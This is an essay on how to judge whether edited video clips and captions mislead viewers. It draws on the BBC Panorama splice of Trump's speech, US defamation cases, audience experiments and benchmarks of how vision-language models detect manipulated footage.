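A benign edit of the same speech gets a different result. Trump said "we're going to walk down" four times in quick succession before the part about cheering. Suppose an editor keeps the first and last of these, cuts the two in between along with a short aside, and continues to the remark that the crowd would probably not cheer so much for some of the legislators. The implied claim is that Trump promised to walk with the crowd to the Capitol and cheer for some members of Congress more than others. He did promise this, and restoring the repetitions doesn't change that. As Carne notes, Trump did not go with the crowd, but viewers could not learn that from any words cut from the speech.

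Moving the end of the clip could change the ruling. If the editor stops after the cheering and drops the remark about some of the legislators, viewers will think the speech was friendlier to Congress than it was. That cut would mislead in a report about the mood of the speech, but it would hardly matter in a report about the route of the march.

### The Masson standard

American defamation law has a similar test for altered quotations, from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile by the journalist Janet Malcolm that made him look like an egotist. The case concerned six quotations, none of which appeared in the same form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

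Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar made a quotation false. The Court thought this unworkable because reporters have to tidy up rambling speech, and the justices saw no way to separate tidying from other changes except by what the words convey to a reasonable reader. They decided that deliberately altering a quotation is not a knowing falsehood unless it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

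One of the six quotations resembles the benign edit of Trump's speech. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better". On tape, he said he "just liked it" during a much longer explanation about his family. The Court found the difference immaterial.

Another passage misled through a cut. Masson's colleague Kurt Eissler had pressed him to keep quiet about his dismissal from an archive of Sigmund Freud's papers. In Malcolm's version, Eissler calls silence "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that Eissler "had the wrong man". On the tape, Eissler also told Masson that he would save face and might get his job back in a few years. Without those words, Masson seems to be refusing to behave honourably, but the full exchange shows that he was also turning down an inducement. The Court called this difference material.

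Comparing the printed words with the tape is much like the second and third steps of the test, but defamation law is narrower because it protects the reputation of the person quoted and does little for the audience. Trump could hardly sue over Prescott's version of his speech, which made him sound milder, even though it could mislead readers just as a harsher cut could. The law also offers little to people who mistook a Serbian crowd for a Dutch one.

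Justice Byron White wanted a stricter rule, under which a writer who knowingly puts quotation marks around words the speaker didn't use has published a knowing falsehood, whether or not the meaning changes. He complained that under the majority's approach a reporter "may lie a little, but not too much". White's rule is easier to apply, and it suits print, where a writer who isn't sure of the words can paraphrase them. It suits video less well, because treating every unmarked join as a misquotation would make the cut that removed Trump's repetitions a falsehood too.

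### False evidence for a true conclusion

Defenders of the *Panorama* edit raise the harder problem of what to do when a clip misrepresents a speech but other evidence supports the conclusion viewers draw from it. Schroeder (2010) addressed nearly the same problem for a federal appeals court in *Price v. Stossel*.

The American network ABC broadcast a clip of Frederick Price, a television evangelist, saying that he lived in a 25-room mansion and owned a $6 million yacht, a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. The presenter introduced this as a boast. In the full sermon, Price was speaking as an imaginary man who was rich but spiritually unfulfilled. ABC apologised, and Price sued.

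Price really was rich. He had a $4.6 million house, travelled in a jet his church owned and had talked publicly about his prosperity. The trial judge therefore found the clip "substantially true" and dismissed the claim. Schroeder reversed that decision because the judge should have compared the clip with the sermon, not with Price's possessions. The appeals court decided only that Price could probably prove the clip false, and left intent and damages open.

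The same reasoning applies to *Panorama*. The New World points out that multiple investigations found that Trump did incite the attack. Even if they were right, viewers of the documentary still formed a false belief about what he told the crowd, which made the evidence that he incited the attack seem stronger than it was. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Masson's case, people readily believe a quotation in which someone condemns himself, because few people say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true. A viewer who would distrust a BBC narrator about Trump might well accept the same point from a clip of Trump speaking.

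The programme could have made its case honestly. Carne suggests that Trump's claims of a stolen election may have fuelled the crowd's anger and that his silence during the riot may have encouraged it.

A ruling on such a clip should say that the edit misrepresents the speech and treat Trump's responsibility for the attack as a separate question with its own evidence. If a true conclusion excused the clip, partisans could manufacture quotations for anything they felt sure of. It would be just as wrong to treat the bad edit as proof that Trump did nothing to cause the attack.

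### Whether intent should count

A clip can mislead whatever its editor intended. Intent matters for assigning blame, but even courts, which can compel testimony, find it hard to establish. Kuntz wrote in the BBC ruling, in a passage Turley reproduces, that wanting to make a public figure look bad is not enough to show actual malice, and that the people responsible for the programme must be the ones with that state of mind. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury at the second trial in Masson's case found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel. A judge who treated falsity and intent as one question might have called the false quotations accurate.

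A judge can record a hidden join without guessing at the editor's motives. Intent can still be a clue to what the clip implies, because an editor who hides a join may have known that showing it would spoil the effect. But an AI system that sees only a clip and a caption has little basis for judging intent, so it should avoid calling the clip a lie. On Viebahn's account, lying means intentionally committing oneself to something one believes is false, so calling a clip a lie also accuses a person.

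### What viewers conclude

The test depends on what an ordinary viewer would think, and someone who has just read the transcript is a poor substitute for that viewer. White made a similar complaint that the majority's rule would have judges measure a change in meaning from their own point of view instead of asking how a jury could see it. An AI system that has already found the full record has the same problem.

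The Court's reasonable reader in Masson's case took the article at face value, in a magazine known for accuracy and with no hint that Malcolm had reconstructed the quotations. The equivalent for a clip is a member of its likely audience who sees it with its caption, pays normal attention and hasn't looked for the original. It also matters when that person sees the clip. Carne doubts that anyone who heard the speech before the riot would have thought Trump had just called for a physical fight. *Panorama*'s audience knew about the riot, which made a violent reading more natural, and that is the audience to consider when judging the broadcast.

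Experiments can replace some of the guesswork. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, randomly assigned 802 Austrian adults to see one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The original was a short interview clip about the importance of Christianity in Europe. The other three posts had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how accurate it was to say that she supported giving preference to Christian refugees. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

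| Version | What participants saw | Average belief in the false claim | Effect compared with the authentic post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The clip with an accurate caption | 3.47 | – |
| Decontextualised | The same clip with the false caption | 3.87 | 0.23, not statistically significant |
| Spliced | The clip intercut with real audio from her other interviews, with the false caption | 4.25 | 0.44 |
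| Deepfake | Altered lip movements and an imitator's voice, with the false caption | 4.01 | 0.30 |

The splice spread the false belief at least as effectively as the deepfake, even though participants found the splice less credible than the authentic clip. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that credibility explained the effect on belief. A judge therefore can't assume a clip is harmless just because viewers would find it suspicious.

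The spliced post also had the false caption, so the effect of the splice itself is the difference between the second and third rows. That difference was small (0.20) and not statistically significant, so the results don't show that splices mislead people more than false captions do. None of the posts significantly changed participants' beliefs about EU refugee policy in general, and only the deepfake significantly damaged their opinion of von der Leyen.

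Viewers also disagreed about what they had seen. When Weikmann and colleagues asked how far the post had contained the claim about welcoming only Christian refugees, the average answer for the splice was 4.03 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2.09. Many participants must have been sure the claim was there while many others barely noticed it. Because viewers vary this much, a judge would do better to estimate how many would reach the false conclusion than to imagine one "ordinary viewer."

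The context around a clip can matter as much as the edit. In *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) showed real visual material out of context to representative samples of 874 and 733 people in two online experiments. Participants found edited video no more credible than disinformation in text or still images, but cheap fakes could mislead people and damage the targeted politician when other users endorsed them. An AI system that judges the video file without the post and its replies may therefore underestimate the effect.

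The effect of out-of-context video also depends on the topic. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 American adults mock news articles. Real video taken out of context made a story about an invented peace deal between Russia and Ukraine more credible than text did. For a false story about the missing airliner MH370, the format made no difference. Fact-checks lowered credibility by roughly the same amount in every format.

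None of these experiments tested the third step directly. To do that, researchers would show one group the clip as posted and another the clip with the smallest missing piece restored, then ask both what the speaker had said.

### Authenticity, impression or context

AI systems should first judge whether footage is authentic and report that answer separately, but they should also judge whether the edit misleads. Ruling only on authenticity, as some people would prefer for simplicity, would pass both the Price clip and the *Panorama* splice, and the Austrian experiment gives no reason to think that splices of real audio mislead people less than deepfakes do. Authenticity should still come first because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker, so two systems with opposite political leanings should agree on it. Rulings about meaning are less certain. Viewers have always argued over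 quotations without official help, and a model that makes the same mistake across millions of posts could suppress a lot of legitimate political argument.

Others would judge the overall impression. People don't remember a clip word for word, and a judge who checks it sentence by sentence can miss a falsehood that comes entirely from the arrangement. Under California law, according to the authorities that Schroeder cites, someone who juxtaposes facts to imply a defamatory connection can be liable even if each fact is correct. Judging the overall impression also protects an editor whose cut is untidy but fair to the event. BBC News relied on this approach to defend the *Panorama* splice.

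"Overall impression" is a weak test because it can mean an impression of the speech or of the speaker, and people's views of the speaker will usually decide the second. The Supreme Court refused to protect altered quotations merely because they were a "rational interpretation" of what someone had said, since readers take a quotation to be the speaker's words and not the writer's reading of them. Viewers make the same assumption about footage with an unmarked splice. A judge should use the overall impression to help write down the implied claim, then check that claim against the record.

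A third group would supply the missing context and leave the conclusion to the viewer. People who disagree about Trump can still agree that two remarks came 55 minutes apart. Viewers also don't have to trust the judge's opinion if they can see the facts behind it. Price lost another of his claims for a related reason. He argued that ABC had implied his church lacked transparency, but the programme had shown viewers the basis for that criticism, so they could decide for themselves whether it was fair.

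But someone still has to choose the context. A note on the *Panorama* clip could quote the call to march peacefully, the warning that "you'll never take back our country with weakness", or the return to the walk at the end of the speech. All three are accurate, but they push viewers in different directions. The only principled way to choose is to work out which false conclusion the edit produced and supply the fact that corrects it, which requires the first three steps of the test. A moderation classifier can't leave everything to the viewer either, because it has to decide which posts need context.

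## What a model can tell from the clip alone

Checking an implied claim takes the full record, but an AI system often has only the clip and its caption. From those it can sometimes spot a cut, recognize a flag or read a street sign, and work out what viewers are likely to conclude, though it usually can't tell what is missing.

### What forensic detectors measure

Forensic detectors search a file for traces of how it was made. Some examine compression. Video files store a complete picture only occasionally and mostly record what has changed for the frames in between, so editing and resaving a video can leave patterns that a single save would not. Others look for errors in motion, such as lips that don't match the sound or shadows that move the wrong way. Deepfake detectors look mainly for generation artefacts, the statistical quirks that AI generators leave in textures and noise.

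A clean cut may leave none of these traces. The frames on both sides of the join came from a camera, so there is no generated texture, and edited television often changes completely from one frame to the next. The editor had to save the file again, but so does anyone who makes a benign edit, and platforms usually recompress uploads, which can erase earlier traces. A clip trimmed only at its start and end has no join at all. A false caption leaves even less to detect, because an old protest video is the same file whether the caption names the right city or the wrong one.

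Detecting a join shows only that the footage was edited. A sudden change in the crowd noise might reveal the second join in the *Panorama* clip, but not how long the gap was or what Trump said during it.

Detectors also raise false alarms about untouched footage. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to refute rumours that he was dead. One detection tool rated the video "96.9 percent AI-generated" while others reached the opposite conclusion, according to Chopra (2026) in *What's real anymore?* GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no signs of AI, but two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results, as Tuquero (2026) reported in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*.

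In *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), verification expert Tal Hagin explains that many detectors look for whatever is statistically unusual, so a real person holding a hand at an odd angle can set one off. Poor copies add false clues. Some viewers thought Netanyahu had six fingers in an earlier speech because low-quality versions distorted the light on his hand.

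A score of 96.9% also doesn't mean that a video has a 96.9% chance of being fake, because that chance depends on how common fakes are among the videos people check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clips are fake, and a tool catches all 20 but also flags 5% of the real ones. That is 49 real clips, so most of the tool's warnings would be wrong.

### Frames and the gaps between them

A vision-language model works from still frames sampled from the video. An encoder converts each frame into numbers that the model processes alongside the caption and the user's question. Some models also take the soundtrack, but others get a speaker's words only if someone supplies a transcript.

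Studies vary widely in how many frames they give a model. *VEU-Bench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o eight frames from each clip and Gemini 1.5 Pro one per second. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) capped all 23 models at 64 frames. Spread over Trump's whole speech, 64 frames would be about 66 seconds apart, and none would show what he was saying. A 12-second clip would get more than five frames per second, easily enough to show a change of shot.

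But models often overlook a break in time even with enough frames. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, planted faults in ordinary videos and checked whether models noticed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.3% of the faults within the picture, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of the faults in time, which included shuffled frames and cuts of several seconds. People caught 97% of the faults in time, and Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model that anyone can download, caught 3.1%.

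The models tended to describe one continuous action instead of reporting the break. In a reversed video of a candle, the wax rebuilt itself, but a model described the candle melting as usual. The researchers also cut a key action out of some videos and asked for a summary. Only 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries added nothing that wasn't shown, compared with 78% of people's summaries. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

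Sethuraman and colleagues blame expectations that the models learned from ordinary video, in which candles melt and people complete every step of a task. They could look inside one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In its early stages of processing, they could detect visual evidence that conflicted with these expectations, but near the end they could detect it no better than chance. High scores on standard video tests don't rule out this weakness, because models can often pass those tests without using the order of events, as *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) notes.

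Viewers also fill gaps between shots. In the 1920s the Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov paired the same shot of an actor's face with different images, and audiences saw hunger, grief or attraction depending on the image. *Clarification of Video Retrieval Query Results* (2021) suggests that audiences assume the shots are related and then find or invent a reason. This is close to Grice's point about relevance, and *Panorama*'s shot of marchers had the same effect on viewers.

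A model that fills in a clip's gaps as viewers do could help write down the claim the clip implies, but it risks then reporting that claim as what happened.

### Accurate posts that suggest a false story

In November 2026, Hu, Wei and colleagues tested this danger on current models in *VisualMontage*. They took 61 videos, mostly of real events such as rescues, fires and rocket launches, and wrote 544 false claims that the full videos contradict. For each claim they prepared a set of 5 to 12 social media posts. Every image was an unaltered frame and the captions were supposed to describe their own images accurately, but together the posts suggested the false claim. For example, pictures of residents waiting and of a rescue boat leaving can suggest that rescuers abandoned the residents, if no picture shows the evacuation in between.

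Twelve models judged whether each claim was true, five times per case. The table shows how often they accepted the false claim, averaged over six proprietary and six open-weight models.

| What the model saw | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim with no posts | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Frames sampled from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Frames sampled from the whole video, shuffled | 7.9% | 8.5% |
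| The misleading set of posts | 61.9% | 68.7% |

The models rarely accepted the claims beforehand, and seldom did after seeing a fair sample of the same video. Shuffling that sample made almost no difference, so disorder alone doesn't explain the result. The misleading sets differed from the samples in both the choice and order of frames, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Larger models weren't reliably harder to mislead. InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest rate, 47.7%, while a larger model from the same family reached 68.0%. The confidence that models reported was also little help in spotting their mistakes. When they accepted a false claim, proprietary models averaged 0.83 out of 1 and open-weight models averaged 0.89.

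One striking post could have done most of the work in each set. To check for this, Hu and colleagues used a measure they call singleton load. They first convert each answer into a support score, which is the model's stated confidence if it accepts the claim, and one minus that confidence if it rejects it. They then show the model each post by itself:

singleton load = the highest support score after any single post − the support score with no posts

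If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose a model that sees no posts rejects a claim with 95% confidence, for a support score of 0.05. If the most suggestive post raises the score to 0.15, the singleton load is 0.10. If the full set raises it to 0.85, the total increase is 0.80, which is 0.70 more than the most suggestive post produced alone.

Claude Haiku 5.5 audited the finished sets and found that 92.65% contained only accurate posts and stayed within the study's limit on singleton load, the effect a post has on a model's answer on its own. Even with every other set counted as a failed attempt, proprietary models accepted the false claims 56.9% of the time and open-weight models 63.3%. However, the audit measured each post's effect on Claude Haiku, so a post that barely changed its answer could have changed another model's on its own.

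These are also error rates for material designed to deceive, so they shouldn't be read as the rates for ordinary posts. All the claims in the main test were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The posts contained still images rather than video, although the sampled frames that models get from a video are not very different.

Taking the majority of five answers changed little. Another model then judged each case after seeing the posts and the first model's answers. This lowered the average share of false claims accepted from 62% to 45% for the proprietary models, but only from 68% to 64% for the open-weight ones. Individual results still ranged from 35.3% to 76.7%. The judges differed between model families, which may explain some of the gap.

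In a smaller test, Qwen3-VL-8B served as both the first model and the judge. The first model accepted 53 of 72 false claims. A judge that saw only the posts corrected eight of those errors but accepted eight false claims that the first model had rejected, so the total did not change. Showing the judge the first model's confidence and reasons along with its verdicts, rather than the verdicts alone, barely changed how many false claims the judge accepted but made it far more confident in them.

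Screening the posts before a model relied on them also worked poorly. When Claude Haiku examined images one at a time, it ranked misleading sets above honest ones about as often as random guessing would. When it examined each set as a whole, it caught 21.4% of the misleading sets and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the honest ones. The same photograph can appear in both kinds of set, so the photograph itself may contain no sign that it is being used to mislead.

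### Text that overrides the picture

The text in *VisualMontage* was meant to be accurate. False text can make a model contradict a picture it had already read correctly. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,000 questions about still images and kept the 920 that all 11 models tested answered correctly. It then added messages arguing for a wrong answer, such as that a bird shown in flight was sitting. A single message cut accuracy by 48.2% on average.

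Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 84.6% of the answers right, while GPT-4o-mini got 16.3%. Messages with a seemingly logical argument lowered accuracy the most overall, but GPT-4o got 79.6% right after those and only 26.4% when the message merely repeated the wrong answer.

Of these, plain repetition is most like a false caption, which usually states a place or date without arguing for it. A false caption may mislead models more easily than the messages in this study, because the photograph of the bird contradicts the message, whereas a burning building can look much the same in Glasgow and Tel Aviv. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the extended reasoning that might have helped some models detect the conflict.

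Models defer to false text about video as well. Sethuraman and colleagues posed as video experts and made false statements about clips, including some that put events in the wrong order. People rejected 89.6% of the statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected fewer than half, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also showed ten seconds of black screen and asked about the steps of a procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to answer only 9.3% of the time.

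A sensible precaution is to have a model describe a clip before it sees the caption. The developer should keep that first description and compare it with the final ruling, since models may change a correct answer after reading the caption.

### Real footage called fake or foreign

Chatbots have made these mistakes in public, sometimes about footage of wars and famine. In August 2025 US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of an emaciated child in Gaza. When a user asked what year they were from, Grok, the chatbot on X, replied that they showed children in a Yemeni hospital in 2016. Other users cited Grok's answer as proof that the photographs weren't from Gaza. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) later traced them to the Associated Press image library, which shows that Jehad Alshrafi took them at a refugee camp in Gaza on 23 July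 2025.

Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok had made the same error about an AFP photograph of another starving child in Gaza. Diesbach, a researcher quoted in the article, said that a chatbot asked where such a picture comes from will typically answer that it could be Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with famine. That would be the right answer for a model that has only the picture, and Grok was mistaken to name one country and one year.

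In March 2026 Grok made both kinds of error about a fire near Glasgow Central Station. It accepted a false caption that placed real video of the fire in Tel Aviv, and it repeatedly told another user that a genuine photograph of the scene was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the video to footage the BBC had also used, and identified the street in the photograph.

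Full Fact (2026) included the same video in a trial of Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. ChatGPT answered that the video matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named the street in Tel Aviv. Precise details like these make a wrong answer look researched.

The trial recorded 39 major errors in five months. Of the 33 that chatbots made before Full Fact published its articles, about a third involved real pictures or video, which the chatbots usually assigned to the wrong event. Two Gemini models misidentified a Corpus Christi procession in Poland, one as a protest in Southampton and the other as a protest by Polish farmers. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and still did so after the fact-check came out. In many of the other errors, chatbots treated AI-generated images as real.

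Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the trial used a developer interface and gave the models links to posts instead of the images or videos themselves. This objection is serious because a model that couldn't open the video would have had to answer from the surrounding text, so its error wouldn't show how well it interprets images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbot could have found published fact-checks online.

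Grok also contradicted itself about Netanyahu's café video. According to Nilsson-Julien, it called the video a deepfake in some replies, citing a coffee level that didn't change and unnatural lip movements. Fact-checkers established that the video was real mostly by using evidence from outside the clip. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves to a video of the café from September 2025, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. The clip did contain one useful clue, a date on the shop's terminal. Sceptics read the year as 2024, but better copies showed 2026.

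## Finding the original footage and comparing it

The footage or context missing from a clip is often elsewhere on the web, in a longer upload, a recording from another camera or an older post of the same pictures. Human fact-checkers find it by searching, and AI systems can now search in much the same way. But even with the right video, a model can still misdescribe the edit.

### Following a clip back to its source

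In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a search procedure for models and test nine models with it. The *Panorama* clip wasn't among their videos, but it is a useful example of how the steps work.

The model first picks details to search with. The speaker, setting and date are safer choices because cutting a speech doesn't change them. The model can't use the story the clip tells, since that may be false, and a search for "Trump tells crowd to fight at Capitol" would mostly return pages repeating or disputing the claim. Yu and colleagues also tell the model to avoid anything that looks AI-generated. The model then writes one query of 5 to 12 words that could pass for part of a YouTube title, such as "Trump full speech Ellipse January 6 2021".

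Each search returns one video. The model compares 16 frames from that video with 16 from the clip and discards the video if the two are clearly unrelated. This filter is deliberately lenient so that it keeps footage of the same event from a second camera. After a failed search, the model looks at the clip again alongside the titles of the rejected videos and tries a different kind of query.

If the video passes, the model compares 64 frames from each video. It lines up the people, places and order of events, then lists what differs. Frames alone aren't enough for speeches. Trump, for example, stands at the same lectern throughout his speech, so the frames may not show a cut that skips 55 minutes. A better method is to look up each phrase from the clip in a transcript of the full recording and note when the speaker said it.

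Most differences between two copies of a video are harmless, such as subtitles, a tighter crop or a channel's logo. The model therefore has to decide whether the differences it found explain the false impression. In the *Panorama* clip, the jump to the fighting line explains it, but the two reversed phrases don't. If none of the differences explains the impression, or part of the clip still has no source, the model writes a query for the missing part and searches again, up to six rounds.

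Two of the instructions would be risky outside an experiment. The model has to treat the retrieved video as "ground-truth evidence", but that video may also be an edited copy. For example, a political party's own upload of a speech could leave out the same sentence as the clip. A system that judges real posts should check who published the retrieved video, whether it runs without a break and whether a longer version exists. The model also has to declare its evidence sufficient in the last round, whatever it has found, so a user would get no warning if the search had failed.

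A model's first impression of a clip can also affect how it reads the evidence. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having one model check the video for contradictions and another search the web, and keeping their reasoning separate. A small trained model then combines their findings. The system was 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the next best one on two sets of short news videos. Some of this gain may not carry over to other clips, because Luo and colleagues chose a trained model partly so that it could learn "dataset-specific distribution biases", such as phrases typical of the fake videos in one collection.

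### What EVID-Bench measures

Yu and colleagues tested the nine models on EVID-Bench, their own collection of 222 misleading videos. Nine professional editors made 150 of them by cutting, reordering or joining real footage, mostly from YouTube. The other 72 are real videos with AI-generated faces, objects or scenes added.

Three researchers checked each video for visible seams. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then viewed the videos without search. An AI-altered video stayed in the collection only if both models failed to spot the alteration. An edited video stayed only if GPT-5.5 judged that Gemini's summary of it matched the false story the editor had intended.

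Each video has three to five false points, which the editor wrote down and the research team reviewed. The benchmark scores models in two ways:

point-level accuracy = false points identified across all videos ÷ false points in all videos

video-level accuracy = videos with every false point identified ÷ all videos

A model that found three of the four points in every video would score 75% on the first measure and zero on the second. Three of the nine tested models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also served as judges, so each helped grade its own answers. The judges decided by majority vote whether an answer matched a point, giving credit mainly for identifying the false impression rather than the editing technique. On a sample of 182 points, their verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers agreed with human annotators 94.5% of the time.

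GPT-5.5 came first, with 61.43% of points and 43.24% of videos. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.34% and 38.74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.90% and 36.90%. Newer models have since appeared and may do better. GPT-5.5's results varied greatly with the type of manipulation.

| Type | What the editor did | Points identified | Videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | Removed critical parts of one video | 72.9% | 60.0% |
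| Causal inversion | Reordered one video to swap cause and effect | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Manipulative montage | Rearranged and re-paced one video to change the impression | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| Narrative fabrication | Joined unrelated videos into a story that none of them shows | 82.2% | 51.9% |
| Magnitude manipulation | Added other footage to exaggerate or play down an event | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Contextual fabrication | Spliced footage into a false time, place or attribution | 88.5% | 84.0% |
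| Three AI-generated types | Swapped faces, changed objects or inserted synthetic scenes | 11.1% to 16.7% | 4.2% to 8.3% |

The overall score understates how well GPT-5.5 handled authentic footage. Based on the figures in the table, it fully explained about 92 of the 150 edited videos (61%), compared with only 4 of the 72 AI-altered ones.

Causal inversion was the hardest kind of edit, probably because the clip contains the same shots as the original, with none added or removed. The model therefore has to check the order of the shots, which Sethuraman and colleagues found models often fail to do. Contextual fabrication was much easier, since finding a video from another place or year exposes most of the deception. However, the benchmark's examples of it all involve splicing, and none is an untouched clip with a false caption, which is the most common form of decontextualised footage.

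The task is hard for people too. In a sample of 54 videos, three researchers with editing experience who were allowed to search identified 57.5% of the points and fully explained 37.0% of the videos. They did far better than GPT-5.5 on AI-altered videos. But they fully explained only 27.8% of the videos that combined several sources, while GPT-5.5 fully explained about 73% of such videos in the full set.

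These scores could be lower or higher than everyday performance. The filtering removed videos that the two models could recognize as misleading without help, so the benchmark is harder than a random batch of misleading posts. But the originals were generally still on YouTube when the models searched, and a clip cut from a private recording or a deleted livestream would be much harder to trace.

The benchmark is also a weak test of whether models can detect edited speeches. The models received only pictures and any on-screen text, without sound, and the six topics are daily life, education, on-the-scene footage, sport, performances and reviews. A model could do well on all six and still be unable to find the join in the *Panorama* clip.

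### Untouched videos and fair edits

A checker that labeled every video misleading would get some of these points right by luck, so false alarms matter too. Yu and colleagues ran three of the models on 60 authentic videos, but did not run GPT-5.5, the highest scorer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly flagged three videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged ten. Most of the false alarms were on reviews and scenes of daily life, where people cut footage casually and often.

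Two detectors of AI-generated images did much worse. They caught almost none of the misleading videos when they averaged their scores over 64 frames. When a single suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, they caught more, but one also flagged 55% of the authentic videos and the other 78%.

The 60 videos are a useful check, but they don't test whether a model can recognise a benign edit. If a model searches for the source of an untouched upload, it may find the same upload and see no differences. A fair two-minute summary of an hour-long meeting differs from the original in dozens of places, and the model has to conclude that none of them matters. To test this, the editors could make two short versions of each source, one fair and one misleading, with about the same number of cuts. A system that treats every missing passage as deception would then fail on half the videos.

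### Finding the source but missing the point

Models often found the original video but misidentified how it had been manipulated. Yu and colleagues call this the most common failure in their search procedure. In one case, an editor had rearranged a comparison of power tools so that a weaker brand seemed to win. Qwen-3.5-Plus found the original on the official channel and stopped searching because the footage matched "frame-for-frame". It then identified the manipulation as misleading on-screen text and missed the changed result.

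Higher-resolution frames sometimes made the model's comparison worse. One editor turned a video about restoring a leather sofa into a review claiming that a cleaning product had ruined it, by showing the restored sofa first and the damaged one last. With frames at 480p, the model identified all four false points in the edit. At 720p, it found the same source but listed added subtitles and moved shots, and identified only one of the four.

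Something similar happened with a video that joined cycling footage from the Tokyo and Paris Olympics into a single chase. The model identified two races when given 64 frames, but when given 128 it detected that the jerseys differed and attributed this to digital recolouring.

The average results agree with these individual cases. GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus both did best with 64 frames, 480p and six rounds of searching. Extra rounds brought in loosely related videos, and the models treated differences from those videos as evidence of manipulation.

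In other searches, the first query was poor and later ones didn't fix it. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly guessed that a video about student life, camping and a storm had two sources. But it searched for the student's video using the title on the screen, kept adding words to that query in later rounds, and never looked for the storm footage. It identified none of the false points.

Models can also make mistakes when their training data lacks relevant information. Qwen3-VL-235B described the iPhone 17 Pro Max as fictional when analyzing a reordered comparison between the phone and a DJI camera. Apple released the phone in September 2025, probably after the model's training data ended.

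In another case, the model got the direction of the edit backwards. The editor had made a light-hearted office vlog look like a record of constant overwork, but the model's answer was that someone had polished it into a corporate promotion. If a model made the same mistake with a political clip, users would read that the clip flattered the person it was made to damage.

Developers could reduce these errors by having the model write down the implied claim before it sees the original. The model would then have to explain how each difference between the two versions supports that claim, and drop any that don't. The search should continue until the model has explained the false impression, even if it has already found a matching video.

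### Photographs with the wrong caption

Researchers have studied false captions mainly with still photographs. NewsCLIPpings, a dataset from 2021, contains about 71,000 examples of news photographs automatically paired with captions from other stories that seemed to fit. Each photograph and caption is genuine and only the pairing is wrong, so examples are easy to produce. But the captions come from ordinary journalism, whereas a hoaxer writes a caption to persuade people.

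Models now get very high scores on some constructed datasets. In *MiD-VLM*, Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026) trained a model on pairs with replaced or partly altered captions, and it reached an F1 of 0.968. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses misleading pairs or flags honest ones. Because 446 of the 700 test pairs were misleading, a model that flagged every pair would get about 0.78.

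The model was much less reliable at identifying what was wrong. In 207 of the 446 misleading pairs, it marked no misleading words. That would be a serious weakness in a system that drafts context notes, since drafting a correction requires identifying which part of the caption is false.

A model may also score high without comparing the picture with the caption. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) uses 545 images from Nepali fact-checks and other sources, each with one true caption and one false one. The best model that used both images and captions scored 94.56 out of 100 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false captions. A model that used only the captions scored 94.65.

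The models could classify the captions mostly by their punctuation. Almost 98% of the true captions ended with a full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that closes a Nepali sentence, compared with about 11% of the false ones. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the models, the scores fell to 73.90 for captions alone and 72.58 with images. Swapping the test images or turning them black changed at most one of 228 answers, so the model given the images barely used them.

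Prasad and Chakravarthi report no test with captions alone, so their score may reflect skill at matching pictures with text, habits in how people wrote the false captions, or both. Khatiwada recommends running such a test on every dataset of this kind. It takes little effort, and developers who use these scores to choose a model should insist on it.

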